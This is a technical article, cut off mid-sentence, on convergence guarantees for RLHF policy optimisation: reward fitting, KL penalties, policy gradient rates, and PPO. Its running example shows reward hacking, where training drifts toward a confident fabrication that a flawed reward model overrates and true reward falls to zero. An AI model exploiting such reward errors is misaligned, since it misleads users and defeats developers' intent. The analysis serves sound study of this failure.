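# Convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what happens to them when the reward is wrong

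## The training problem and what convergence means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model, now usually a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where a good output is hard to specify but fairly easy to recognise. For example, most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, though hardly anyone could write a formula for helpfulness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations written by people. They then show raters pairs of the model's responses and fit a reward model, a second network that scores responses, to the raters' choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce responses that score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this method widely known in 2022.

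A convergence guarantee is a theorem about that last stage, or about reward fitting and the last stage together. It gives conditions under which training ends near some target, and sometimes how long that takes. Almost all the theorems measure success by the scores that drive training. Those scores come from a fitted model and may differ from what the developers want from a response, which is a quantity nobody observes.

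### Prompts, responses and comparisons

Prompts x come from a distribution ρ, and the model answers each with a response y. A policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response to each prompt. A language model is a policy that writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(y | x) is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*).

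The true reward r(x, y) scores a response as the designers or raters really want it scored. Raters never report that number. They report choices. In one comparison that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts can change, and the rater preferred that answer. To get from choices back to rewards, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons in which the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference in reward:

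P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

Two equally good responses each win half the time. A response whose reward is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time, and one whose reward is 1 higher wins 73%. The model therefore allows for raters' mistakes, but only if they become rarer as the gap widens at exactly the rate given by σ. It also assumes that all raters share a single r, which is doubtful because they differ in expertise, attention and values. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring these differences can bias the fitted reward.

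The fitting itself is maximum likelihood. The proxy reward r̂ is the function, among those the network can express, that maximises the sum over all labelled comparisons of

log σ(r̂(x, preferred response) − r̂(x, rejected response)).

The likelihood depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves it unchanged, so the data cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) removes this ambiguity by requiring the average reward under a chosen policy to be zero. Adding c(x) does not affect training, which also depends only on these differences, but it complicates the measurement of reward errors.

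### Three responses

A single prompt with three possible responses is enough to show most of what can go wrong.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward r | Proxy reward r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before reinforcement learning. In this example, it nearly always gives A, an adequate answer. B is better and has a higher proxy reward, though not by quite enough. C is a bad answer with an inflated proxy reward, such as a confident fabrication in a style that raters tend to like.

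This reward model does reasonably well on ordinary checks. Its average absolute error on responses from the reference policy is 0.028, and it ranks 89% of pairs of distinct responses from that policy in the same order as the true reward. The problem is its score for C. Only about 2% of all pairs drawn from the reference policy include C, so comparisons collected this way provide little evidence for correcting that score.

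The reference policy earns an average true reward of 0.54 and an average proxy reward of 0.532. A policy that maximises the proxy reward without any constraint always gives C, which earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Researchers call this kind of outcome reward hacking.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

Developers usually do hold the policy back. They subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and maximise

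J(r̂, π) = E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with prompts from ρ and responses from π. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over the same prompts and responses, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In the example, a policy that always gives A has a divergence of about 0.1, and one that always gives C has a divergence of 4.6. The coefficient β > 0 sets the price. Liu and colleagues give the usual reason for paying it: the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far from its starting point may collect high scores from the model's weaknesses without getting better.

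This objective has an optimum that one can write down. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, derive it with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y | x) to zero gives log(π/π_ref) = r̂/β plus a constant, and the constraint then fixes the constant. A different route takes about as long and yields something extra. Fix a prompt, drop x from the notation, and define

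π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β).

Z is there only to make the probabilities sum to one. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r̂(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substitute this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The terms in log π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(r̂, π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π_β and positive otherwise. So π_β is the unique maximiser, and any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_β). *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to turn a bound on the objective into a bound on the policy. A shortfall of ε means a divergence of ε/β from the optimum, so the bound on the policy is loose when β is small.

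The optimum is the reference policy reweighted by score. Responses with zero probability under the reference policy stay at zero whatever their score. The odds between any two other responses change by a factor equal to the exponential of their score difference divided by β. In the example, the odds of C against A start at 1 to 90, and the optimum multiplies them by exp(0.5/β). According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the policy stays near the reference for large β and, as β goes to zero, concentrates on the highest-scoring responses with nonzero reference probability, which here means C. As β decreases between these limits, the true reward of the optimum rises a little and then falls.

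Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses the same formula. The formula expresses reward differences in terms of ratios of policy probabilities, so DPO can fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### One step or many

There are two ways to describe how a model answers a prompt. In the one-step description, called a contextual bandit, a prompt arrives, the policy picks a whole response and receives a reward, and the episode ends. In the multi-step description, called a Markov decision process (MDP), the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the state. Every token earns zero reward except the end-of-response token, which earns the score of the whole response. Han and Hu write the same objective in both forms, with identical expected total reward.

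Training algorithms can work with either. A policy gradient method samples responses and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does much the same, but clips the ratio of new to old token probabilities so that a large change in one update adds little to the objective.

A theorem about the bandit does not automatically apply to the MDP, or vice versa, even if the two have the same objective. The bandit has one action for every possible response, while the MDP has one action for every token in the vocabulary but a separate state for every partial response. Both the number of bandit actions and the number of MDP states are astronomical, so a bound proportional to either is too large to be useful. The two descriptions also differ in discounting. Many classical results concern MDPs in which a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, with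 γ below 1, and their bounds contain factors such as 1/(1 − γ)². The token process of Han and Hu has no discounting, so γ is 1 and the factor is infinite. The one-step description has no future rewards, so γ is effectively 0 and the factor is 1. Huang and colleagues work in the bandit setting, which they regard as a fair model of one-shot answers.

### What "converges" can mean

The word covers at least four different claims, and their worth differs a great deal.

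A weak form of convergence is that training reaches a stationary point, a setting of the parameters at which the gradient of the objective is zero, even if the policy is poor. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) called this the "folklore" guarantee for policy gradient methods. It requires little more than a smooth objective and well-behaved estimates of the gradient. Researchers still prove results of this kind because they can do so for algorithms close to those used in practice. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) bound how far the policy is from stationarity when PPO uses clipping, old samples and a critic (a network that predicts the eventual reward from a partial response), with the reward held fixed throughout.

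The three responses show that a policy can be nearly stationary and still far from optimal. Suppose the policy has one parameter per response and converts the parameters into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising, which is called a softmax. The gradient for response y is then π(y) times the difference between r̂(y) and the policy's average reward. If the policy has drifted to 0.998 on A and 0.001 each on B and C, the gradient has a length of about 0.001. Training has almost stopped, yet the average proxy reward is 0.50 when 1 is available. Huang and colleagues cite the type of inequality that applies here, in which the shortfall is at most a constant times the length of the gradient times the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability for a response and the current policy's. That ratio is 1/0.001, or 1,000, so multiplying it by the gradient's length gives about 1, which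 is too large for the bound to be useful. A small gradient indicates a nearly optimal policy only if the policy still gives decent probability to the best responses, a property that theorists call coverage.

Global convergence is the stronger claim that training approaches the highest achievable value of its objective. Proving it requires some structure that rules out suboptimal stationary points. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives a simple example. For the loss it studies, smoothness is enough for gradient descent to reach a stationary point, and if the loss is also convex (bowl-shaped in the parameters), that point is the global optimum. The matching property for a reward being maximized is concavity. As Huang and colleagues point out, expected reward under a softmax policy is not concave, so proofs for policy gradient methods need other arguments.

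Convergence theorems also differ in what the policy converges to. With one parameter for every state and action, the set of possible policies contains the best one. Agarwal and colleagues treat this case separately from restricted sets of policies, which may not contain it. For the penalised objective, the target is π_β, which by design falls short of the highest proxy reward. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), "optimisation error" means the gap between the learned policy and a stationary point of the training objective, which need not be an optimum.

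Neither claim by itself bounds the number of updates needed. For plain policy gradient with a softmax, Agarwal and colleagues prove global convergence only as the number of iterations goes to infinity. For natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient, they prove that 2/((1 − γ)²ε) iterations suffice to come within ε of the optimum, so halving ε doubles the bound. Convergence to a stationary point can also have a rate. The bound of Su and colleagues shrinks as T^(−2/5) after T updates, under a suitable schedule of step sizes and batches, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many updates. It bounds stationarity and the critic's error, but not lost reward.

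An iteration count that assumes exact gradients leaves out the sampled responses needed to estimate gradients in real training, so Huang and colleagues count gradient steps and samples separately. Human labels must be counted too. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on a DPO-trained policy's shortfall in true reward, in terms of the number of labelled comparisons. The bounds apply to true reward because the paper assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, and that the set of policies contains the optimum (realisability). "Sample complexity" may therefore refer to the number of model responses used to estimate gradients, or to the number of human judgements, which are more expensive and provide information about the true reward.

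### Where true reward goes missing

Call π_best the policy that maximises J(r, π), the penalised objective with the true reward in it, and π̂ the policy that training delivers. The loss that matters is J(r, π_best) − J(r, π̂). Add and subtract each policy's value under the proxy, and the loss splits into three:

J(r, π_best) − J(r, π̂) = [J(r, π_best) − J(r̂, π_best)] + [J(r̂, π_best) − J(r̂, π̂)] + [J(r̂, π̂) − J(r, π̂)].

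The first bracket is the proxy's error at the best policy. The penalty is the same under either reward, so it cancels, leaving the average of r − r̂ over the responses that π_best gives. The last bracket is the proxy's error at the learned policy, which is the average of r̂ − r over the responses that π̂ gives. The middle term compares π_best and π̂ under the proxy alone. No policy scores above the proxy's maximum, so this term is at most the gap between that maximum and J(r̂, π̂). That gap is the optimisation error in the strict sense.

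Cen and colleagues use this split in one of their proofs, then drop the middle part because their π̂ maximises the proxy objective by definition. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) uses the same split without the penalty and bounds the middle part separately.

With no penalty in the example, π_best always gives B and π̂ always gives C. The error at the best policy is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The middle part is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is negative because C outscores B on the proxy. The error at the learned policy is 1 − 0 = 1. The three parts add up to 1, which is all the true reward available, and the optimisation error is zero.

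A global convergence theorem shows that the middle part, the optimisation error, approaches zero. It does not bound the other two parts, because the true reward appears in neither its assumptions nor its conclusion. In the three-response example, training could converge as such a theorem guarantees while the true reward fell from 0.54 to 0. A theorem about stationary points does not bound even the middle part without a further condition such as coverage. If r̂ equals r up to a shift, the other two parts cancel and the global convergence theorem is enough. If r̂ is within δ of r on every possible response, those two parts add up to at most 2δ. But δ is a worst-case error over all responses (1 in the example), whereas fitting a reward model controls the average error over responses in the data.

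The two error terms are hard to interpret separately because the level of the reward is arbitrary. Adding 0.3 to every proxy reward lowers the error at π_best by 0.3 and raises the error at π̂ by 0.3, but doesn't change training. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* avoids this problem by measuring both errors relative to the average error under the fine-tuned starting policy. In the example, this changes the errors from 0.2 and 1 to 0.192 and 1.008, with the same sum.

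More human comparisons can shrink these two terms if they include the right responses, but more gradient steps cannot. More steps may well enlarge the error at the learned policy, because training favors responses with high proxy reward, including overrated ones. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how this usually happens. The comparisons come from the initial policy, so early in training the proxy agrees well with the "gold" reward that stands in for the true one. Later, the policy moves to responses that the comparisons barely cover, and the two rewards diverge. For the three responses, the average of r̂ − r is −0.008 under the reference policy and approaches 1 as the policy approaches the proxy's optimum.

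## Policy gradient with a fixed reward

The optimisation error is the best understood of the three parts of the loss in true reward. Theorists fix the reward function, either a proxy or the true reward, and ask whether gradient ascent finds the policy that maximises it.

### The gradient for one prompt

Take a softmax policy for one prompt with K possible responses: π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(y′)), where the parameter θ(y) is called the logit of y. With no penalty, the objective is the average reward J = Σ π(y) r̂(y). Raising θ(y) by a small amount h raises π(y) by hπ(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers every other π(y′) by hπ(y)π(y′). Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

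∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y) · (r̂(y) − J).

The bracket is the advantage of y, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward. A step of size η therefore changes each logit by η times the response's probability times its advantage. The change always has the same sign as the advantage, but it is tiny for a response the policy rarely gives, even if that response has a high reward.

In the multi-step description, the same formula holds for each action a in each state s, with an extra factor for how often the policy gets there:

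∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Here V is the expected discounted return, d(s) is the share of discounted time the policy spends in state s, and A(s, a) is the advantage of taking action a in state s.

In the three-response example, the reference policy has an average proxy reward of 0.532, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.032, 0.268 and 0.468. C has the largest advantage but only a 1% probability, so with a step size of 2/5 its logit rises by only 0.0019, while B's rises by 0.0096 and A's falls by 0.0115. Three steps give the following:

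| Step | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.5320 | 0.5400 |
| 1 | 0.8981 | 0.0917 | 0.0101 | 0.5326 | 0.5408 |
| 2 | 0.8962 | 0.0935 | 0.0102 | 0.5332 | 0.5417 |
| 3 | 0.8943 | 0.0954 | 0.0103 | 0.5338 | 0.5425 |

The proxy and true rewards both rise slowly at first. If we continue the calculation numerically, B becomes more probable than A after about 60 steps, and the true reward peaks near 0.99 after about 700. C, the proxy's optimum, becomes more probable than B only after about 1,700 steps, and by step 2,000 the true reward has fallen below 0.05.

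### Why ascent works without concavity

J is not concave in the logits, even when there are only two responses, with rewards 1 and 0. In that case J = σ(u), where u is the logit of the response with reward 1 minus the logit of the other, and this S-shaped curve bends upwards when u is negative. For example, J is 0.018 at u = −4 and 0.5 at u = 0. At the midpoint, u = −2, a concave function would be at least the average of these two values, 0.259, but J is only 0.119.

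Gradient ascent can still succeed, because the objective has no suboptimal stationary points at finite logits. A softmax gives every response positive probability, so the gradient can vanish only if every advantage is zero, which means that all the rewards are equal. However, the gradient also tends to zero as the logits diverge and the policy approaches a corner, where it always gives the same response. This happens at every corner, whether or not that response is the best one. If one response is strictly best, the optimal policy is itself a corner, so the logits have to diverge for the policy to approach it. A convergence proof must show that they diverge towards that corner and not another.

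Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that gradient ascent makes the value of every state converge to its optimum in a discounted MDP. The proof assumes that the policy has one logit per state and action, that the starting distribution gives every state positive probability, and that the step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8. They first show that no update lowers the value of any state, so the values rise to limits. If some action were still better than average in the limit, its probability would have to tend to zero, because the gradient does, and so some logits would have to diverge. Most of the proof derives a contradiction from this divergence and the way gradient ascent moves each logit. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and they conjectured that convergence could take time exponential in quantities such as the number of states.

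### From a gradient inequality to a rate

A year later, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, found a rate. For one prompt, their argument is short. Let y* be the best response and δ the shortfall r̂(y*) − J. The gradient is at least as long as its component for y*, which is exactly π(y*) · δ, so

‖∇J‖ ≥ π(y*) · δ.

In the near-stationary example, this inequality related the shortfall to coverage, with its constant equal to 1. It is a Łojasiewicz-type inequality, called non-uniform because the factor π(y*) changes during training.

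The other ingredient is smoothness. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gradient changes by at most 5/2 times the distance moved in the logits, and it follows that a step of size 2/5 raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/5. Let c be the lowest probability that the policy gives to y* at any point in training. Then

δ_{t+1} ≤ δ_t − (c²/5) · δ_t².

Taking reciprocals shows that 1/δ grows by at least c²/5 at every step, so the shortfall δ is at most 5/(c²t) after t steps. This is an O(1/t) rate, so taking ten times as many steps makes the bound one tenth as large.

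The argument works only if c is positive, which Mei and colleagues establish using the earlier theorem. Since π(y*) tends to 1 and is never exactly zero, it has a positive minimum, but the theorem gives no usable value for that minimum. They show that when training starts from the uniform policy, c is at least 1/K, which makes the bound 5K²/t. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, K² is around 10^940.

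In the three-response example, π(C) falls to about 0.0094 as the policy shifts toward B. The bound is then roughly 57,000/t, which guarantees a shortfall in proxy reward below 0.1 after about 570,000 steps. In the numerical calculation, the shortfall drops below 0.1 after about 1,700 steps. Such constants are worst-case limits, so they predict training time poorly.

Mei and colleagues prove that the 1/t rate cannot be improved, since for large t the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. Close to the optimum, the gradient is at most a constant times the shortfall, and progress per step is proportional to the square of the gradient.

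### Corners and chains

One of their experiments shows that the dependence on c is real. They started training from two similar policies, with three responses whose rewards were 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The first policy gave these responses probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and was close to optimal after 100 steps. The second, which had the first two probabilities swapped, moved towards the second-best response and took more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

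Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, describe the mechanism as self-trapping. Suppose the policy nearly always gives a second-best response, B in the running example. It still occasionally gives worse responses, such as A, which pull the average reward below B's and so give B a positive advantage. Because B's probability is close to 1, its logit can grow faster than that of the best response, C, which is rare. Near the corner, C gains on B only once π(C) is at least 0.75 times π(A). The ratio π(C)/π(A) starts at 0.011 and takes almost 500 steps to reach 0.75. Huang and colleagues prove that a detour of this kind can be exponentially long even when training starts from a good pretrained model.

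To remedy this, Mei and Osband weight each term of the gradient by a function of advantage times surprisal (minus the log of the probability), so that rare, bad responses count for little. The limiting version drops responses with negative advantage. The bound on the time to leave a policy concentrated on a bad response then grows only with the logarithm of the odds against the best response, and the O(1/t) rate still holds. Their proofs assume a separate logit for each response. They give a counterexample in which prompts share parameters and the method stops at a suboptimal policy. In an image-classification experiment with a shared network, however, it recovered from bad starts faster than plain policy gradient.

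With many steps per episode, things can get far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct an MDP with at most three actions per state, start from the uniform policy, spread the starting distribution evenly over the states and allow exact gradients. Even so, the number of steps needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is at least

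(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ))),

where |S| is the number of states and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent is itself exponential in the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

The states form a chain. In each state, the best action yields a high return only if the policy already acts well in earlier links of the chain. Until it does, an action with an immediate reward does better, so training lowers the best action's probability. The longer this goes on, the lower that probability falls and the longer it takes to recover. Li and colleagues show that learning the best action in a state takes at least on the order of the time for the state two links back, raised to the power 1.5. After ten such two-link steps, the original time is raised to a power of about 58.

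This is a deliberately constructed worst case, and nobody has shown that language-model training resembles it. But it rules out any general claim that softmax policy gradient is efficient in the multi-step setting.

### Faster rates for penalised objectives

Mei and colleagues also study an objective with an entropy bonus, E[r̂(y) − τ log π(y)], where τ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. In the gradient, r̂(y) − τ log π(y) replaces r̂(y). The extra term grows as a response becomes rare, which pushes its logit back up.

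The optimum is a softmax with logits r̂/τ, up to an additive constant. Let ζ be the vector τθ − r̂ with its mean subtracted, so that ζ is zero at the optimum. Each update multiplies the length of ζ by at most 1 − τη · min π, where min π is the current probability of the least likely response. That probability stays above some positive number c throughout training, so the shortfall decays at least as fast as exp(−2τηct), up to a constant factor. This is called linear convergence because the number of correct digits grows linearly with the number of steps.

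The linear rate applies to the regularised objective, not to the reward alone. It carries over to the penalised objective of RLHF, which one can rewrite as

J(r̂, π) = E[r̂(y) + β log π_ref(y) − β log π(y)].

This is an entropy-regularised objective with τ = β and a modified reward, which is bounded if the reference policy gives every response positive probability. Training therefore converges linearly to π_β, with constants that depend on the modified reward's range. In the example with β = 0.1, π_β gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.21, 0.43 and 0.35. Its average proxy reward is 0.81, and its true reward is 0.54, the same as before training.

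A smaller penalty moves the optimum closer to the maximum of the reward, but training approaches it more slowly because the least likely response has a very low probability there. Mei and colleagues consider training with the bonus and then switching it off. The first phase takes a number of steps that grows like e^(1/τ).

Agarwal and colleagues had earlier used a different penalty, KL(uniform ‖ π), which reverses the usual order of the arguments. It goes to infinity as any action's probability goes to zero, and they used it to prove a polynomial bound on the number of steps. The entropy bonus and the usual KL penalty discourage small probabilities much less strongly, and the usual KL penalty stays finite even when the policy gives some responses zero probability.

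These results need a separate logit for every action. In *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) extend the linear rate to policies whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features, with possibly infinite sets of states and actions. The tabular argument for keeping probabilities away from zero fails in this setting, so they instead find conditions on the features under which the KL term grows without limit as the weights do. Since training never worsens the objective, the weights must then stay bounded. They also assume that the features can represent the action values of every policy exactly, up to a shift in each state, and acknowledge that this will not always hold in practice. The result covers continuous-time training with exact gradients, and its rate depends on the starting point. It does not cover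 a language model whose features are also trained.

### Natural policy gradient and mirror descent

Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change of parameters alters the policy. For a softmax with separate logits, this cancels the factors d(s) and π(a | s), the cause of the slow corners. Each logit moves in proportion to its advantage alone. For one prompt, the policy update is

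π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η r̂(y)).

Exact mirror descent gives the same formula. Each step maximises η times the expected reward, minus the KL divergence from the current policy, and the solution reweights the current policy by the exponentiated reward.

Starting from π_ref, T updates give a policy proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(ηT r̂(y)). That is π_β with β = 1/(ηT), although the objective contains no penalty. Stopping early therefore has exactly the same effect as a KL penalty in this setting. A convergence rate follows at once. Since π_β maximises the penalised objective, it does at least as well there as the policy that always gives y*, whose divergence from the reference is log(1/π_ref(y*)). Hence

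shortfall after T updates ≤ log(1/π_ref(y*)) / (ηT).

The bound no longer depends on the lowest probability along the path, and it depends on the starting probability only through its logarithm. Agarwal and colleagues derive their iteration count for discounted MDPs from a similar bound for a uniform starting policy, log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T), where |A| is the number of actions. Their bound does not depend on the number of states or the distribution of starting states, so the exponential times that Li and colleagues found cannot occur here.

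Adding a KL penalty to mirror descent makes convergence linear. The update for one prompt becomes

log π_{t+1} = (1 − ηβ) · log π_t + ηβ · log π_β + constant,

and every error in the log-odds shrinks by the factor 1 − ηβ, whatever the probabilities are. Chen and colleagues cite several proofs of linear convergence for regularised MDPs as well.

Faster convergence is an advantage only if the reward is right. With a step size of 2/5, natural policy gradient raises the average proxy reward in the example to 0.81 in 25 steps, while plain policy gradient needs about 1,500. At that point the true reward is 0.54 for natural policy gradient and 0.95 for plain policy gradient. Both methods end at C, but plain policy gradient reaches B first because C is too rare for its probability to change much early on. Natural policy gradient raises the probability of C from the start, and its true reward never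 exceeds 0.61. If the rare response had been the good one, natural policy gradient would have had the higher true reward.

### What each assumption does

The theorems share most of the following assumptions, and language-model training violates several of them.

- Exact gradients. The update needs the policy's average reward over all responses, and natural policy gradient needs the advantage of every response, including those it almost never produces. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a tutorial, makes the same assumption in order to isolate the optimisation problem. Without it, a run of unlucky samples can drive the policy into a bad corner.
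- One parameter per action. If responses share parameters, raising one logit moves others, and suboptimal stationary points can appear. The best policy may also lie outside the class. For a version of natural policy gradient with features, Agarwal and colleagues bound the shortfall by a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus two that need not shrink with T. One reflects errors in estimating action values from samples, and the other reflects how badly the features fit those values in the states that a good policy visits.
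- Full support. A response with zero probability has zero gradient and stays at zero. If that response is y*, the Łojasiewicz inequality reduces to ‖∇J‖ ≥ 0, and the mirror descent bound is infinite.
- A starting distribution that reaches all states. Mei and colleagues give an example made of separate one-step problems, in which a problem that never comes up in training has zero gradient and is never learned. With separate logits for each prompt, this is what happens to prompts missing from the training set. In the token-by-token description the assumption fails outright, because the states include half-written responses and training starts only from prompts. The policy still reaches those states, but perhaps so rarely that d(s) makes their gradients negligible.
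- Bounded reward. The smoothness constant of 5/2 is for rewards between 0 and 1, and it grows in proportion to their range. Without a bound on the range there is no step size known in advance to be safe. A learned reward model has no natural limits on its scores, so developers have to impose them. The step size in the discounted theorems is also tied to (1 − γ)³, which is zero for the undiscounted token process.

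Recent work has focused on the first assumption. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies training from a uniform start with one sampled response per update. The paper bounds the regret, which is the total reward lost over n updates compared with always giving the best response. Regret grows only polylogarithmically with n if the step size is at most Δ_min²/(120 · Δ_max · log(nK)), where Δ_min and Δ_max are the gaps between the best reward and the second-best and worst rewards, respectively. For the proxy rewards in the example and 10,000 updates, the largest permitted step is about 0.00006, roughly 6,000 times smaller than the 2/5 used with exact gradients.

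Much of that caution may come from the proof, but not all of it. Lattimore (*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, 2026) proves for a continuous-time model of the same algorithm that, when the step size is a large enough multiple of Δ_min², regret on some problems grows in proportion to n, even for large n. This is compatible with a 2024 theorem of Mei and co-authors, which Lattimore cites, that sampled policy gradient converges to a unique best response with probability one for any constant step size. That theorem concerns the limit, and the policy may spend an extremely long time near a bad corner first. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) relaxes Lattimore's condition, with a threshold for logarithmic regret that scales as 1/K. When K is the number of possible whole responses, such a step is far too small to use.

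## Guarantees for PPO, the usual training algorithm

Plain policy gradient discards each batch of responses after a single update. Generating responses with a large language model is slow, so PPO makes many updates on each batch. It weights the older responses by probability ratios, clips the effect of those ratios, and often stops early if the policy has moved too far. It also replaces exact advantages with estimates from a learned critic. With these changes, the average update no longer equals the true gradient, so the convergence proofs for plain policy gradient do not apply.

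### How the update departs from the gradient

In each cycle, PPO generates a batch of responses with the current policy, π_old, and makes K updates on it. After the first update the policy π differs from π_old, so PPO weights each token a, written in state s, by the ratio w = π(a | s)/π_old(a | s). A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens up to and including a, but such products can quickly become very large. A hundred ratios of 1.05, for example, multiply to about 131. PPO uses only the token's own ratio, which corrects for the change in how often the policy chooses that token in state s, but not for the change in how often it produces the partial response that leads to s.

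*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting bias is at most proportional to the distance between the current parameters and those of π_old. The first update of a cycle has no such bias, and later ones can have more. For a fixed number of cycles with exact gradients, making K updates per cycle divides by K the part of the paper's bound that reflects unfinished optimisation, but adds an error proportional to η²(K − 1)(2K − 1), where η is the step size. The product (K − 1)(2K − 1) is 0 for K = 1, 21 for K = 4 and 171 for K = 10. Reuse therefore helps most when the step size is well below the largest safe value, and can hurt when the step size is already ideal.

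Clipping introduces a different bias. For a token with estimated advantage Â, PPO maximises

min(w · Â, clip(w, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · Â),

where clip confines w to the range from 1 − δ to 1 + δ. If Â is positive, this expression is flat once w exceeds 1 + δ. If Â is negative, it is flat once w falls below 1 − δ. A flat objective has no gradient, so the token drops out of the update.

In the three-response example, we treat each response as one action and assume that the batch matches the reference policy's probabilities exactly. With δ = 0.2 and a step size of 2/5, B's probability passes 0.108 after nine or ten updates, and its samples stop contributing to the gradient. The true gradient is then 0.028 for B's logit and 0.005 for C's, while the clipped gradient is 0.0025 for B's and still about 0.005 for C's. C's logit therefore rises twice as fast as B's, whereas under the true gradient it would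 rise less than a fifth as fast. This lasts until a new batch resets the ratios to 1.

PPO estimates a token's advantage by adding up the later changes in V(s), the critic's prediction of the final reward, with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. At λ = 1 the sum is the final reward minus V(s), which is a noisy estimate. A smaller λ reduces the noise but relies more on the critic. Su and colleagues separate the critic's error at the current state from its errors at later states. The error at the current state shifts the advantage of every possible next token equally and cancels on average. Errors at later states do not cancel, because the choice of token affects which states follow. Without discounting, their total weight can reach 1 − λ^(H−1) for a response of H tokens, which is 0 at λ = 1 but 0.99 at λ = 0.95 with 100 tokens.

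Even with a perfect critic and no clipping, a finite batch differs from the distribution it was sampled from. Repeated passes over the batch fit the policy to its sampling noise, and more passes cannot average that noise out.

Many implementations stop a cycle once the KL divergence of π from π_old, measured on the batch, exceeds a limit. This limits how far the policy drifts and how much clipping occurs. But the check uses the same data that the updates fitted, so the divergence on new responses may still be large. The limit also restarts with each batch, so unlike the KL penalty, it does not keep the policy near the reference policy over a whole run.

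### A bound with a learning critic

*On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Jin, Li and Wang, 2024) already accounts for clipping and repeated updates in its proof of convergence to stationary points, but its result depends on the error of the advantage estimates, which it takes as given. Su and colleagues instead analyze the critic as it learns alongside the policy.

Their theorem needs strong assumptions. The expected reward must be smooth in the policy's parameters, and the reward function must stay fixed. The critic's loss must be locally convex, grow at least quadratically away from its minimum, and have a minimiser that predicts the expected reward exactly. Su and colleagues acknowledge that starting from a fine-tuned model does not establish these conditions on the critic. Every policy must give every token at least some minimum probability p, which caps the ratios at R = 1/p.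 With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, R is at least 50,000 unless one can verify a smaller cap. The KL divergence from π_old must also stay below a limit κ on average over everything π_old might generate, not just over the batch.

The theorem bounds the average squared length of the gradient over T updates. Part of the bound shrinks as training goes on. Another part, which enters multiplied by at least 4, does not:

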